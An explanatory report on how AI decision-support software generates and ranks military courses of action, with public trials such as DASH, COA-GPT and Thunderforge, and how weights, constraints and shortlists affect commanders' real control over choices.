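# Human control over AI-supported military planning, logistics and force protection

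## What do planning, logistics and force protection involve, and where does AI come in?

Military planning means deciding how a force will carry out a mission, including which units go where, in what order, with what supplies, and what they will do if the enemy does something unexpected. Logistics keeps those units fed, fuelled, armed and in repair. Force protection keeps troops, bases, borders and convoys safe from attack or intrusion. Much of the daily work in all three is collecting figures, watching screens and writing documents, and armed forces now give part of it to artificial intelligence (AI). The AI is usually part of a decision support system, which is software that gathers data and offers assessments or options to a person who decides. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems to the 1970s, when developers wrote the rules by hand as long decision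 trees. Newer systems learn patterns from data.

### The work of a headquarters staff

A staff is the group of officers and soldiers in a headquarters who gather information, prepare plans and coordinate units for a commander. According to a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, staffs exist because no commander can absorb everything that bears on a decision. Each staff section therefore covers one subject, such as intelligence, supply or terrain, and passes a judgement upwards. The US Army Combined Arms Center's reference guide for staff officers, *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), says that the work involves long hours and that a commander's instinct will likely overturn the result.

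The US Army plans with a seven-step method called the military decision-making process. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process // Organizing and Conducting Planning*, says the method is meant to let commanders and staffs apply critical and creative thinking to a problem so that the commander can decide well. The method is stable, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned's 2015 handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, already had the first five steps in their present order.

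Planning begins when a headquarters receives a mission. The staff collects maps and orders and works out how much time it has. The commander usually leaves at least two-thirds of that time for subordinate units to prepare, so a headquarters with 36 hours before an attack has about 12 to produce its order. The staff then analyses the mission, separating what it knows from what it must assume and listing the constraints, which are the conditions an option must meet to be considered. Next it develops courses of action, which are possible plans for carrying out the mission, and prepares several if time allows.

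The fourth step tests each plan, typically in a war game. Officers gather round a map, where one side briefs an action, the intelligence officer reacts as the enemy, and the first side adjusts its move. The officer in charge then rules on what happened, often using a calculator that estimates relative combat power and casualties. Staffs discard any plan that turns out to be infeasible, unacceptable, incomplete, unsuitable or barely different from the others. The guide tells them to keep "what the commander wants" out of the analysis, and not to defend a plan because they wrote it.

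The staff compares the surviving plans only after the war game, usually by ranking them against agreed criteria. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes and issues the orders. In practice, staffs return to earlier steps as they learn more, although the steps are formally set out in sequence.

Each section also maintains a running estimate, which continuously assesses whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether the force can support the operations planned next. *ATP 5-0.2-1* gives an example from fuel supply. A brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, has 200,000 gallons on hand, enough to manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. The supply officer should ask for 400,000 gallons more, and the staff should set a line beyond which no unit advances, in case the fuel does not arrive.

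*Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 paper on large-scale combat operations by Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, reports that commanders frequently leave meetings without what they need to make a decision, because their staffs have briefed stock levels and vehicle counts instead of conclusions. Some headquarters also update their running estimates only once or twice a day, in time for the next meeting. The War on the Rocks essay treats the running estimate as the natural place to start using AI. That seems right for updating the estimates, but the conclusions are harder to improve. Faster software would not fix some of the causes that Villanueva and colleagues list, such as junior officers who do not know the context of an operation and commanders who cannot or will not say what information they need.

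### Logistics and force protection day to day

Logistics covers supply, transport, maintenance and medical care. In artillery resupply, for example, each unit reports how much ammunition it has, how fast it is using it and how much it expects to need over the next one to three days. A planner works out which units will run short first, finds stocks and trucks, and picks a road that is open and reasonably safe. US Army staffs still coordinate this by voice, email and chat, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

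The sample planning chart in *ATP 5-0.2-1* lists engineers, military police, chemical-defence troops and a bomb-disposal team under force protection. The everyday task, though, is guard duty. A soldier watching a fence or a bank of camera feeds sees something move and has to judge whether it is a person or a stray dog before sending a patrol. Usually there is no threat, and each false alarm deprives the patrol of sleep. After enough false alarms, the guard may stop taking warnings seriously.

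### Three kinds of software

Wood and colleagues argue that people who discuss military systems should avoid the word "AI" where they can, because a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. Three kinds of system matter for planning, logistics and force protection.

An optimiser searches for the best schedule or allocation under rules written by a person. The rules specify the decisions to be made (which truck takes which load), the constraints (no truck above its capacity, no closed roads) and what to minimise, such as total driving time. Even ten trucks and ten loads allow 3,628,800 pairings, far too many for a planner to check by hand. Methods for searching so many options are well established, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to the routing tools of FedEx, UPS and Amazon. Optimisers typically fail because of their inputs. For example, if nobody enters that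 a bridge is down, the schedule will send trucks across it.

Predictors and classifiers learn from past examples. A predictor estimates a quantity, such as the number of shells a battery will fire tomorrow. A classifier sorts things into categories, such as "person", "vehicle" and "animal" in a camera image. Both are sometimes wrong, and testers can measure how often only if the test cases resemble conditions in the field, which is hard to ensure in war.

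Language models, trained on large amounts of text, read and draft documents. An agent is a language model with access to other software, so it can carry out a series of steps such as looking up stock levels, running an optimiser and writing up the result as a draft order. According to the War on the Rocks essay, the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what it finds into options within seconds, while leaving target selection to people. In August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, for document-heavy planning and logistics work, to its GenAI.mil platform. Wood and colleagues say only that vendors advertise language models as producing clear and concise briefings. A fluent paragraph can contain a wrong figure, and readers cannot detect the error from the writing alone.

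One product may combine all of these. A demand forecast feeds an optimiser, and a language model explains the resulting schedule in plain English. If an officer doubts the recommendation, the problem may be a bad forecast, a missing constraint or a faulty explanation of a sound plan, and each requires a different check.

CSET defines an AI decision support system by its functions, whatever technique it uses. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco require a system to perform all six of the following:

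| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and connects them in one knowledge base | Sensor reports, weather, stock levels, orders, briefing slides |
| Generate | Produces information and suggestions suited to a user's role | Units likely to run short of ammunition, with ways to resupply them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A duty officer's dashboard |
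| Automate | Carries out many of the steps that follow a decision | Formatted orders and situation reports |
| Share | Gives other authorised users access to the knowledge base | Versions filtered by security clearance |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Updates to a logistics planning system without retyping |

Most of this work is clerical, which is why it is useful. AI produces options under "generate" and sends out orders under "automate". The human decision has to come after the options are produced and before the orders are sent.

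Maven Smart System is the best-known example. This American platform merges data from many military systems and intelligence sources into one interface built around a digital map, and the data-analysis company Palantir is its main software integrator. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes it from "Maven", the wider Pentagon programme, which also includes software that recognises objects automatically. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020, without much success, but had made it central to its targeting by 2022. The often-repeated claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000 refers to this targeting work. Targeting remains the system's main use, but the first contract, worth $480 million in May 2024, also covered Transportation Command, which moves American forces and supplies,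 as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every regional command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set the end of the fiscal year as the deadline for making it a "program of record", a status that brings steadier funding, according to a second DefenseScoop report (2026). The number of users is less certain. There were reportedly more than 20,000 in May 2025, and CSIS extrapolates to roughly 80,000 from Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months.

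### Three shortages

"We do not have enough people" can mean several things, and the case for AI changes with the meaning.

If an army has too few recruits, it can't fill all the jobs that require someone to be physically present, such as guarding a gate or driving a truck. Staffing one sentry post around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes three soldiers a day, plus others to cover leave and illness.

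Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, describes battalion staffs, the lowest level at which this kind of planning takes place, as young and inexperienced. Lieutenants, the most junior officers, often run whole staff sections. Usually, one person writes a plan for movement and manoeuvre, and the contributions on supply, protection and other functions are only loosely attached. Scott recommends a printed, pocket-sized booklet of procedures, but warns that inexperienced staff may accept borrowed templates without checking whether they are correct. The same concern applies even more strongly to a finished plan generated by AI. China appears to be taking this risk, as the War on the Rocks essay reports that its procurement documents present AI decision support partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps.

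Planners can also run short of time even when there are enough of them with enough experience. The American process for planning a day's air missions takes 72 hours because targets, weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers must all fit together, and changing one affects the others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that this timeline dates from the Vietnam War and has persisted because the task is complex and existing tools are limited. Extra staff might not shorten it, since many steps can't start until others are finished.

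Camera software might reduce the number of guards needed without helping a battalion whose planners are all inexperienced 24-year-olds. A drafting tool would save those planners hours, but a lieutenant who could not have written the plan would have trouble seeing what is wrong with it. The tool can therefore save time without making up for the planners' inexperience, or it can hide that inexperience.

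### Approving and choosing

Two phrases dominate discussion of human control. A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Suppose a base has a camera network and a small patrol drone. The guard is in the loop if the drone stays on its pad until the guard presses a button, and on the loop if it takes off whenever the cameras detect movement and the guard can call it back. Systems of the second kind existed by the 1980s. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis could then engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators had switched that mode on.

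Both phrases describe who can permit or stop an action, but not where the options came from. Approving an option is different from choosing one. A person approves by not using a power to refuse, but choosing also requires alternatives, some understanding of how they differ, and a reason to prefer one. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He was promising at least human approval, and that promise would hold even if the person saw only one option.

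The gap is easier to see in planning and supply, where the software produces a document that somebody signs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose an extension of Maven that would update a draft ammunition order by the minute for a commander to review and send. A commander who sends the order has approved it and is in the loop by any definition. But if the software compared a dozen ways of dividing the shells among the batteries and displayed only one, most of the choosing happened before she looked at the screen.

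Commanders have always picked from a shortlist that other people prepared, and they do not attend every war game. The use of a shortlist (here, the options a system shows a person after discarding the rest) is therefore no objection to the software. The difference lies in how easily a commander can examine what was left out. In the Army's process, the staff records the strengths and weaknesses of each plan during the war game, Villanueva and colleagues expect officers to be able to show their work when asked, and whoever rejected an option is probably nearby to explain why. To give a commander the same opportunity, software would have to keep the discarded options and the reason for discarding each, and someone on the staff would need the time and experience to question them.

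## How does software produce courses of action and rank them?

Planning software follows roughly the same steps as a staff. It turns an order into goals and constraints, generates candidate courses of action, discards those that break a constraint, simulates the rest, scores and ranks them, and displays a shortlist. Some products skip steps or change their order. Most of this happens before a commander looks at the screen, and it depends on choices that someone, perhaps a staff officer or a programmer at the vendor, made earlier.

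### From an order to a planning problem

Orders are written in prose, but most software needs more structured input. Suppose a brigade tells a battalion to open a road by 06:00 so that other units can pass. Somebody has to enter the open road as the goal and the battalion's vehicles and fuel as limits. The deadline is harder to classify, because the order may not make clear whether it is a constraint or one criterion among several. If it is entered as a constraint, the software rejects a plan that opens the road at 06:20, even if that plan would halve the expected casualties. Entering it as a criterion keeps the plan on the list with a lower score for speed.

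In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose having a language model read the order. Park works at South Korea's defence ministry and Kim at its Agency for Defense Development. In their design, the model extracts the stated tasks, the purpose of the operation and constraints such as a river. It must also supply the implied tasks, which the order leaves out. For example, a battalion told to take a hill may first need to secure the road leading to it. Park and colleagues want more precision at this stage than at any other, because a mistake here is likely to produce a flawed plan.

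People also prepare the material that the software uses. War on the Rocks reports that before a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, the vendor standardised the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material. The trial therefore did not test the software on the problem in the form a headquarters would receive it.

US Space Command, which directs American military operations in space, did similar groundwork when it tried out AI for its 2026 campaign order. According to *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026), teams first compiled the manuals, doctrine and references that the tools would use. The organisers also gave each of four teams a "lens", such as treating Space Command as the command that others support, or as the one that supports them. The team that treated it as the supported command came up with the most options. The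 organisers had therefore influenced the number and kind of options before the teams began prompting the tools.

Software can also narrow the problem by itself. MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes a drone flight planner that retrieves the weather, adversary positions and no-fly zones. The planner picks out the factors most relevant to the mission's goals and constraints, then generates a route. If it wrongly treats a factor as irrelevant, the route won't account for that factor, and a reviewer who sees only the route may not notice.

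### Constraint solvers

A constraint solver, like an optimiser, works from decisions and rules that a person has written out. It fills in one decision at a time. When a rule makes it impossible to continue, the solver goes back and tries another value, so it does not have to examine every combination that begins with the same mistake.

Suppose four companies, two of them equipped with tanks, must cross a river that has three bridges. There are 81 ways to assign the companies to the bridges (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). If one bridge cannot carry tanks, 36 remain. If, in addition, no bridge can take more than two companies before dawn, 22 remain. A solver that has searched the whole problem can guarantee that no other assignment satisfies the rules, and a well-designed one can record which rule eliminated each of the rest. If no assignment satisfies all the rules, the solver reports that, and the staff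 has to decide which rule to relax.

A commander can't use a list of 22 plans if many of them are the same plan with the two infantry companies swapped. If the software displays the three highest-scoring plans, all three may be nearly identical. A staff would reject plans that barely differ, but for software to do so, somebody has to choose a rule, such as "at least two companies must use different bridges".

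The solver is also limited to the options allowed by the problem it was given. An experienced planner might think within a minute of holding one tank company back as a reserve, but that option is not among the 81 possibilities because whoever set up the problem required all four companies to cross.

### COA-GPT: a language model and a simulator

With a language model, nobody has to write out the whole problem in this way. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) is an early example from the US Army's research laboratory. It used versions of GPT-4 that newer models have long since overtaken, but it is still useful because the prompt, the scoring rule and the results were published.

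The prompt contained the mission, a description of a river with four bridges, the position of every unit and a few lines of doctrine on forms of manoeuvre and on attack and defence. The model had to order each friendly unit either to move to a point, fighting whatever it met on the way, or to engage a particular enemy unit. A modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, then simulated the plan with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy ones. The enemy was a fairly easy opponent. Its ground units drove to fixed positions at the crossings and fired when a unit came within range, while its aircraft flew a set patrol.

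The game score added 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. These values reflect a judgment about what matters in the battle. Destroying one enemy unit exactly offsets losing a friendly one, which many commanders would dispute. The mission was to destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side of the river, but the published rule gives no points for seizing it.

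Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. With text input and no human help, the plans scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. The best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score. However, COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, and the expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this may be because COA-GPT issued all its commands at the start, while the expert and the other systems could adjust throughout the battle. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that the experiment compared fixed plans with methods that could adapt. A commander who looked only at the total score would have had little idea of the difference in casualties.

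The scores improved after human feedback, which consisted of two fixed instructions. The second told the model to send only the scout unit to one named bridge, split the other ground forces into two groups and move them against the enemy's artillery. This instruction contained most of a plan, so part of the improvement is due to the person who wrote it.

Two features of the design matter for the commander's choice. First, the prompt instructed the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. A staff uses these tests to reject plans, but here the model that generated each plan also generated the justification for keeping it. Second, the commander was to choose and refine a plan before the simulator produced any figures, whereas the US Army's method puts the war game before the choice. Running the simulator earlier would easily fix this, at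 least where a usable simulator exists.

### The South Korean architecture

Park and colleagues propose separate software for each stage of planning. They reject a single model that turns raw data into a plan, because commanders must be able to justify their decisions and such a model gives them little basis for doing so. With separate software, if a plan turns out badly, an officer can check whether the fault was in how the order was interpreted, the picture of the enemy or the simulation.

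The system builds its picture of the enemy using different kinds of models for images and video, speech and text, and data that arrive continuously. It adds what it has learned from enemy doctrine, for instance that artillery tends to sit behind high ground, and a generative model then estimates where unseen units might be. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. This distinction would also be useful in the ranking, because a plan that does well only if the estimated positions are correct is riskier.

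Next, the system generates friendly courses of action. Park and colleagues give the example of a battalion that has to take a hill and a road, and they claim that current AI can produce every possible option if it has data on routes, enemy positions and available forces. This is hard to believe because the number of options grows so quickly. The four companies and three bridges above gave 81 combinations, and letting each company set off at any of ten times raises that to 810,000. A real system has to leave most possibilities unexamined, and a commander would benefit from knowing how it chooses which to examine.

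The system then simulates each friendly plan against the most likely enemy plan and compares the results by probability of success, expected damage and reliability. It is supposed to show the commander how it reached each prediction and in which phase of the battle an advantage or problem appears.

A friendly plan that does best against the enemy's most likely move may do badly against the second most likely, and the ranking would not show this. The simulator would also learn partly from plans that experts picked as best in tactical discussions, so a high score might only mean that a plan resembles what experts tend to like. Park and colleagues leave validating their design to future work and give no formula for combining the three criteria, although the formula can decide which plan ranks first.

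### A worked example of scoring

The simplest formula is a weighted score:

S = sum of (weight × rating)

A weight is a number that sets how much one criterion counts relative to the others, and the weights normally add up to 1. In the following invented example, a staff rates three courses of action from 0 to 10 on speed, troop safety and supply economy. The last two columns show the scores under two sets of weights, which are listed in the same order as the criteria.

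| Option | Speed | Troop safety | Supply economy | Score with 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 9 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.7 and comes first. Moving 0.1 of the total weight from speed to safety reverses the order, although nothing about the enemy, the ground or the plans has changed. With the first weights, one extra point for speed makes up for losing about 1.7 points for safety, and with the second, only one. No calculation can establish which set of weights is right, because that depends on how much danger to soldiers the commander will accept to arrive sooner.

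B has an odd position in this example. Keep the weight on economy at 0.2, and call the weight on speed *w*, which leaves 0.8 − *w* for safety. The scores are then:

- A: 4.2 + 5*w*
- B: 6.8 − *w*
- C: 8.2 − 4*w*

B beats A only if *w* is below about 0.43, and it beats C only if *w* is above about 0.47. No value of *w* meets both conditions, so a system that shows only the top-ranked option will never show B, however the commander divides the weight between speed and safety.

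Yet a commander who has no idea what the weights should be risks the least by choosing B. If safety should have had the whole 0.8, choosing A would lose her 4.0 points, because A scores 4.2 and C scores 8.2. If speed should have had it, choosing C would lose her 3.2 points, because C scores 5.0 and A scores 8.2. The most she could lose by choosing B is 2.2 points, also when speed should have had the whole 0.8.

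B may still not be the best choice. If a commander is confident that speed deserves a weight between 0.4 and 0.5, the most she could lose is 0.4 with either A or B and 0.5 with C, so B no longer has an advantage over A. But she can only make this comparison if the software shows her B.

A constraint can have a larger effect than a weight. If the staff requires a safety rating of at least 5, the software removes A before it ranks anything. With the first set of weights, B then beats C by 6.3 to 6.2, and a commander who sees only those two may not know that a much faster plan existed. If somebody had rated A's safety at 5 instead of 4, A would have stayed on the list and won with 7.0, so it would be reasonable to ask who gave it the 4 and on what evidence.

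Before the commander sees a result, other people may have picked the criteria, converted hours and casualties into ratings, set the weights and the minimum for safety, and decided how many options to display. Some of these choices may be her own, as when her staff give speed a weight of 0.5 because she told them it mattered most. But if that weight is a default setting that nobody at the headquarters has looked at, the vendor has made a military judgement for her.

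Leaving a criterion out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, and the criteria most likely to be missing are the ones that are hard to count. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) gives the example of the American body count in Vietnam. Units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, and the count was a poor measure of the enemy's determination to continue. In a later study by General Douglas Kinnard, only 2% of American commanders considered the count an effective measure of success. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, still sees a use for numbers, and he cites work on 752 battles that found force ratios and casualty estimates useful. But he argues that morale, leadership and surprise also decide battles, and that attempts to quantify them reliably have had little success.

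### When a language model does the ranking

When software ranks plans by a weighted score, an officer can change a criterion's weight from, say, 0.5 to 0.4 and see whether the ranking changes. A language model asked to rank three plans gives an order and some reasons in prose. It has no list of criterion weights that she can open and edit. If she asks for one, the model will write some numbers, but these numbers and the reasons may have had nothing to do with how it arrived at the order.

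A language model's ranking can also depend on the order in which the options are presented. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Peiyi Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge pairs of answers, and found that they could make a weaker model beat a stronger one on 66 of 80 questions by changing which answer came first. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Lin Shi and colleagues tested more models and found that the effect varied between models and tasks, and depended strongly on how far apart the answers were in quality. This is a concern for military planning because the plans on a shortlist are often close in quality. These experiments used older models and civilian questions, so they don't establish how often a current model would reorder military plans. A headquarters could easily test this by submitting the same three plans in all six possible orders.

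The effect of a prompt's wording is harder to test because there are endless ways to phrase a request. At the Space Command event, teams changed tools between the first and second day and tried several styles of prompt, which let them compare the results. Making such comparisons is good practice, but if the tool and the prompt change together, nobody can tell which one caused a difference.

The same request can produce different plans. Goecks and Waytowich attribute the spread in COA-GPT's scores to differences between the plans it wrote for the same mission, because StarCraft II, where the plans were tested, is mostly deterministic. A commander who asks twice may therefore get two different shortlists, even before the plans are ranked.

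Some planning problems may also be too large for a language model to solve by itself. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, points out that a model performs a limited number of operations for each token, the small unit of text it reads or writes. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports his conclusion that a model will make things up when a task needs more computation than that allows. The argument applies less to an agent that passes the calculation to a solver, although the agent can still give the solver the wrong problem.

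A sounder design would have the language model only propose ratings, citing evidence for each, and have ordinary code do the multiplication. The ratings could still be wrong, but an officer could see that the model had given course of action A a 4 for safety, check the evidence, and change the rating.

### What is public about Thunderforge and Agent Network

The Pentagon has two prominent projects in this area and has published much more about their purpose than about how they work.

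Thunderforge is a prototype for planning large operations. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American armed forces, chose Scale AI to lead it. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military asked for software that would summarise large volumes of information, draft plans and orders, run automated war games, and compare the advantages, disadvantages and risks of different courses of action. The American headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe were to use it first, for work such as developing campaigns and allocating resources across a region.

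The system combines language models from Scale AI and Microsoft with a data-sharing platform from the defence technology company Anduril. The announcement contained few specifics, so Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) inferred from other recent military experiments that the language models would extract details from documents and write drafts for staff officers to review. Scale AI promised that the tools would always be "under human oversight". It declined to tell The Washington Times (2025) what the contract cost.

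Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). Scale AI has since advertised a 36% saving in planning time in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item about the company's e-book, attributes the figure to an unnamed defence research organisation. It also repeats a claim that AI agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, while specialist programmers need weeks. If so, staffs could simulate far more plans, but they would also have to check scenarios whose assumptions no specialist had written.

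Agent Network followed in June 2026. The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, names Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, as contractors, and three regional commands as partners. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO, says the project ranges from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. Officials expect the agents to recommend courses of action as well as analyse data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

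The official descriptions of the human role do not quite match. The Department of War promises that commanders will remain "in charge of every decision", while MeriTalk describes people in supervisory roles. A supervisor might approve each recommendation, or might monitor them and step in occasionally. The launch announcement doesn't specify which, or how the agents generate and rank options, how many they discard, and whether a commander can see the discarded ones. It includes a promise of rigorous testing during development and fielding, but no results.

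Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy who knew the weights could predict which plans the software would favour, but this doesn't justify keeping them from the commanders who use it. Commanders may also face the more basic problem that nobody has the information. A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Washington Technology that many defence offices are now building their own agents, and that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge.

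## How good are the plans?

The Pentagon announced Agent Network without any test results, so most public evidence about the quality of AI-generated plans comes from smaller trials. The most widely quoted figures are from the US Air Force, which ran three trials in 2025 under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Staff at three American military colleges also tried AI tools with their students. These trials measured different things, from the share of valid plans to how often students opened the software.

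### The DASH trials

In each DASH trial, developers quickly built software for one part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. In DASH 1, American and Canadian operators worked alongside the developers for two weeks, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The Air Force claimed afterwards that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

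At DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, crews had to choose the best available weapon system for a target that had already been identified. Six companies and one military team watched crews do this without software, then built and tested their tools. In the final demonstrations, crews working alone competed with crews using the software, and the organisers measured speed, quantity and quality. The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, and that accuracy was "on par" with human performance. In one case 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

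Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team behind the trials, was more cautious when he spoke to reporters that September. The software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he explained that a plan might use a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. He said two weeks had left no time to build in checks. Breaking Defense adds that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct.

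The general's account is compatible with the official one, because crews make mistakes too. But even if software is as accurate as a crew, its plans can take longer to check because it produces more of them. Suppose 70% of options are valid in both cases. About one of a crew's three options will be bad, compared with about 90 of the software's 300, and an officer who spends a minute on each of those 300 will need five hours. Developers can filter out bad options automatically, but only for mistakes that somebody has anticipated, and nobody had written a rule about cloud.

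Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, wants to keep the uses of AI narrow for now. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues that operators can second-guess the software if the problem is simple enough for them to have a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like. Matching one weapon to one target is probably that simple, but the problems in the next trial were harder.

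### DASH 3 and the 97% figure

For DASH 3, in September 2025, the Air Force brought in American, Canadian and British operators and again had seven teams build tools. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, investigating an odd electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, a January 2026 article by an Air Force public affairs writer, reported the results. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met that standard.

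The first problem is that this comparison sets the best tool against typical human performance. The best tool may have beaten the others partly by luck. If six equally good tools each had an 80% chance of producing a valid plan, and evaluators judged 30 plans from each, the top scorer would typically get close to 90%. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97% and 48% unless the evaluators judged very few plans, but Henley's article gives neither the number of plans nor the other tools' scores.

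Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents, but the winning vendor was the one that had cleaned up the material for its software beforehand. People forgot or misremembered some of what they had read.

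The stress was reasonable to include, since war is stressful and often unfamiliar. The data were less realistic, because the trial replaced the classified performance figures that operators normally use and know well with unclassified approximations, so that civilian companies could take part. A crew might do much better than 48% with its own figures, and a tool might do much worse than 97% if its vendor had not prepared the data.

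The 97% also doesn't show whether the best tool would have avoided the mistake with the infrared weapon. According to Henley, the simulation could not fully include weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (made-up outputs). That is encouraging, but the errors in DASH 2 were omissions rather than hallucinations.

Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps that the programme identifies between a problem and an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, and errors at different steps were independent, only about 67% of plans would come through all 13 without an error. Someone would have to catch the errors in the other third. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force ran another trial in May 2026 that combined several AI tools, according to DefenseScoop's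 *shadow operations center-nellis* page. Accumulated errors of this kind would appear when tools are combined.

All the DASH figures come from the organisation that ran and promoted the trials. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense says who judged the plans, what counted as "tactically valid" or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. These details matter a great deal for the claim about quality, but they hardly affect the claim about speed because the advantage is so large. The Air Force could answer most of these questions by publishing the scoring rules and each tool's scores.

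### Experiments at three military colleges

The US Army Command and General Staff College tested AI on mission analysis, the second step of the Army's planning method. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) compares 14 students who worked mostly by hand with two who built AI agents on a Palantir platform. One agent read all the scenario documents and produced running estimates, tasks, constraints and risks. Another worked only on intelligence. A third combined their results into a mission statement, a timeline and proposed criteria for comparing courses of action, and a fourth turned everything into a briefing without access to the original documents. The 14 students took about five hours. The other two took two hours, including one to set up the agents, so a second problem might have gone faster.

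Weist and Kepley scored the agents' work by its "equivalence" to the human staff's, with 100% meaning an exact match. The whole briefing scored 60%, or 90% without the slides that depended heavily on graphics. The agents could describe terrain and enemy positions in words but could not draw the maps and diagrams, which brought the intelligence section down to 30%. The agents also left out elements such as risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley attribute to gaps in the agents' instructions.

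A score of this kind measures how closely the agents' work resembles the students', not how good it is. If the 14 students had misread the enemy's intentions, an agent that read them correctly would have lost marks. Weist and Kepley thought the agents' mission and problem statements were clearer than the students', but an equivalence score cannot reward that. They mention no independent judge and report only one comparison, on one scenario. The 90% is also generous, because a commander needs the map to see whether a plan fits the ground.

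Better instructions would easily fix the missing risk assessments. The omission is still worrying, because a commander could read a clear, well-organised briefing and not notice that nobody had considered what might go wrong. Weist and Kepley acknowledge that a polished document can also hide disagreements about priorities that a larger staff would have argued out. They say people must validate the output, but in their experiment a team of two would have had to do the checking that 14 people normally share.

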